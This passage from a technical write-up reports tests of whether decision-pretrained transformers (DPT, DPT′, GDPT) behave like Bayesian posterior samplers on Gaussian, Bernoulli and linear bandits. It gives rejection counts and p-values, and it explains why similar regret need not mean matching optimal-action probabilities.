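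A random shuffle would not have worked as an alteration. If the original order is random, shuffling doesn't change the distribution of histories, so the differences average to zero even for a network that is sensitive to order.

The martingale test requires predictions of rewards, which DPT does not make. Chen and colleagues therefore built two variants. DPT′ predicts the optimal action and its reward, while GDPT predicts the next action and reward in histories generated by posterior sampling. Starting from a fixed history, they let each network generate 5,000 continuations and compared the average action probabilities at the end with those at the start. They repeated this for various lengths of history and continuation. At a significance level of 5%, the numbers of tests that rejected the conditions were:

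| Condition and network | Gaussian | Bernoulli | Linear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficient statistics, DPT | 24 of 24 | 12 of 12 | 20 of 20 |
| Sufficient statistics, DPT′ | 24 of 24 | 12 of 12 | 20 of 20 |
| Sufficient statistics, GDPT | 24 of 24 | 12 of 12 | 20 of 20 |
| Martingale, DPT′ | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Martingale, GDPT | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 20 of 20 |

The largest p-value for sufficient statistics was 0.0002, and most were far smaller. The two martingale tests that did not reject, with p-values of 0.099 and 0.094, were both among the 15 Bernoulli tests in which GDPT had collected the starting history itself. Several of the other 13 tests rejected narrowly, and only eight would still reject after a correction for running 15 tests.

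The DPT′ martingale results are weak evidence, because even a perfectly trained DPT′ could fail the martingale test. It predicts the reward of the optimal action, which is usually higher than that of the action the agent takes. For the two treatments, it would simulate a success rate of 3/4 whichever treatment it sampled, instead of 2/3 for the first and 1/2 for the second. The average probability that the first treatment is optimal would then fall from 0.667 to 0.653 after one simulated patient.

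GDPT provides a cleaner test because it learns to predict what comes next. However, its reward predictions are Gaussian, so they can't exactly match rewards that are always 0 or 1. In the linear problem, the exact predictions for a given action are Gaussian, but all 20 tests rejected the martingale condition, with p-values of at most 0.0005.

The altered histories were also unusual. Fifty rewards almost never arrive in ascending order by chance, and the replacement noise was nearly twice as spread out as the real noise. A true posterior sampler would handle these histories correctly, but a network may make larger errors on them than on ordinary ones.

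Sensitivity to order does not explain all the failures. Lee and colleagues left out each observation's position because order rarely matters, but Chen and colleagues' main networks included it. In a further experiment on Gaussian bandits, Chen and colleagues redesigned DPT and DPT′ so that order could not affect the output. Sorting then made no difference, but every test with replaced rewards still rejected the condition, and so did every martingale test of DPT′.

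These results don't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the network fits its training distribution exactly. The p-values show that the deviations are detectable, but they don't measure their size. With 5,000 histories, if the change in one action's probability has a standard deviation of 0.05 across histories, an average change of 0.005 is about seven standard errors from zero. Such small deviations may reduce reward only slightly. On Gaussian bandits, GDPT's regret closely followed that of posterior sampling even though GDPT failed every test.

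Similar regret therefore does not show that a network matches the optimal-action probabilities. For example, if the two treatments have posteriors Beta(2,2) and Beta(1,1), both have an expected success rate of 1/2. Posterior sampling gives each treatment half the time, but an agent that gives the first only 10% of the time has the same expected regret in that round.
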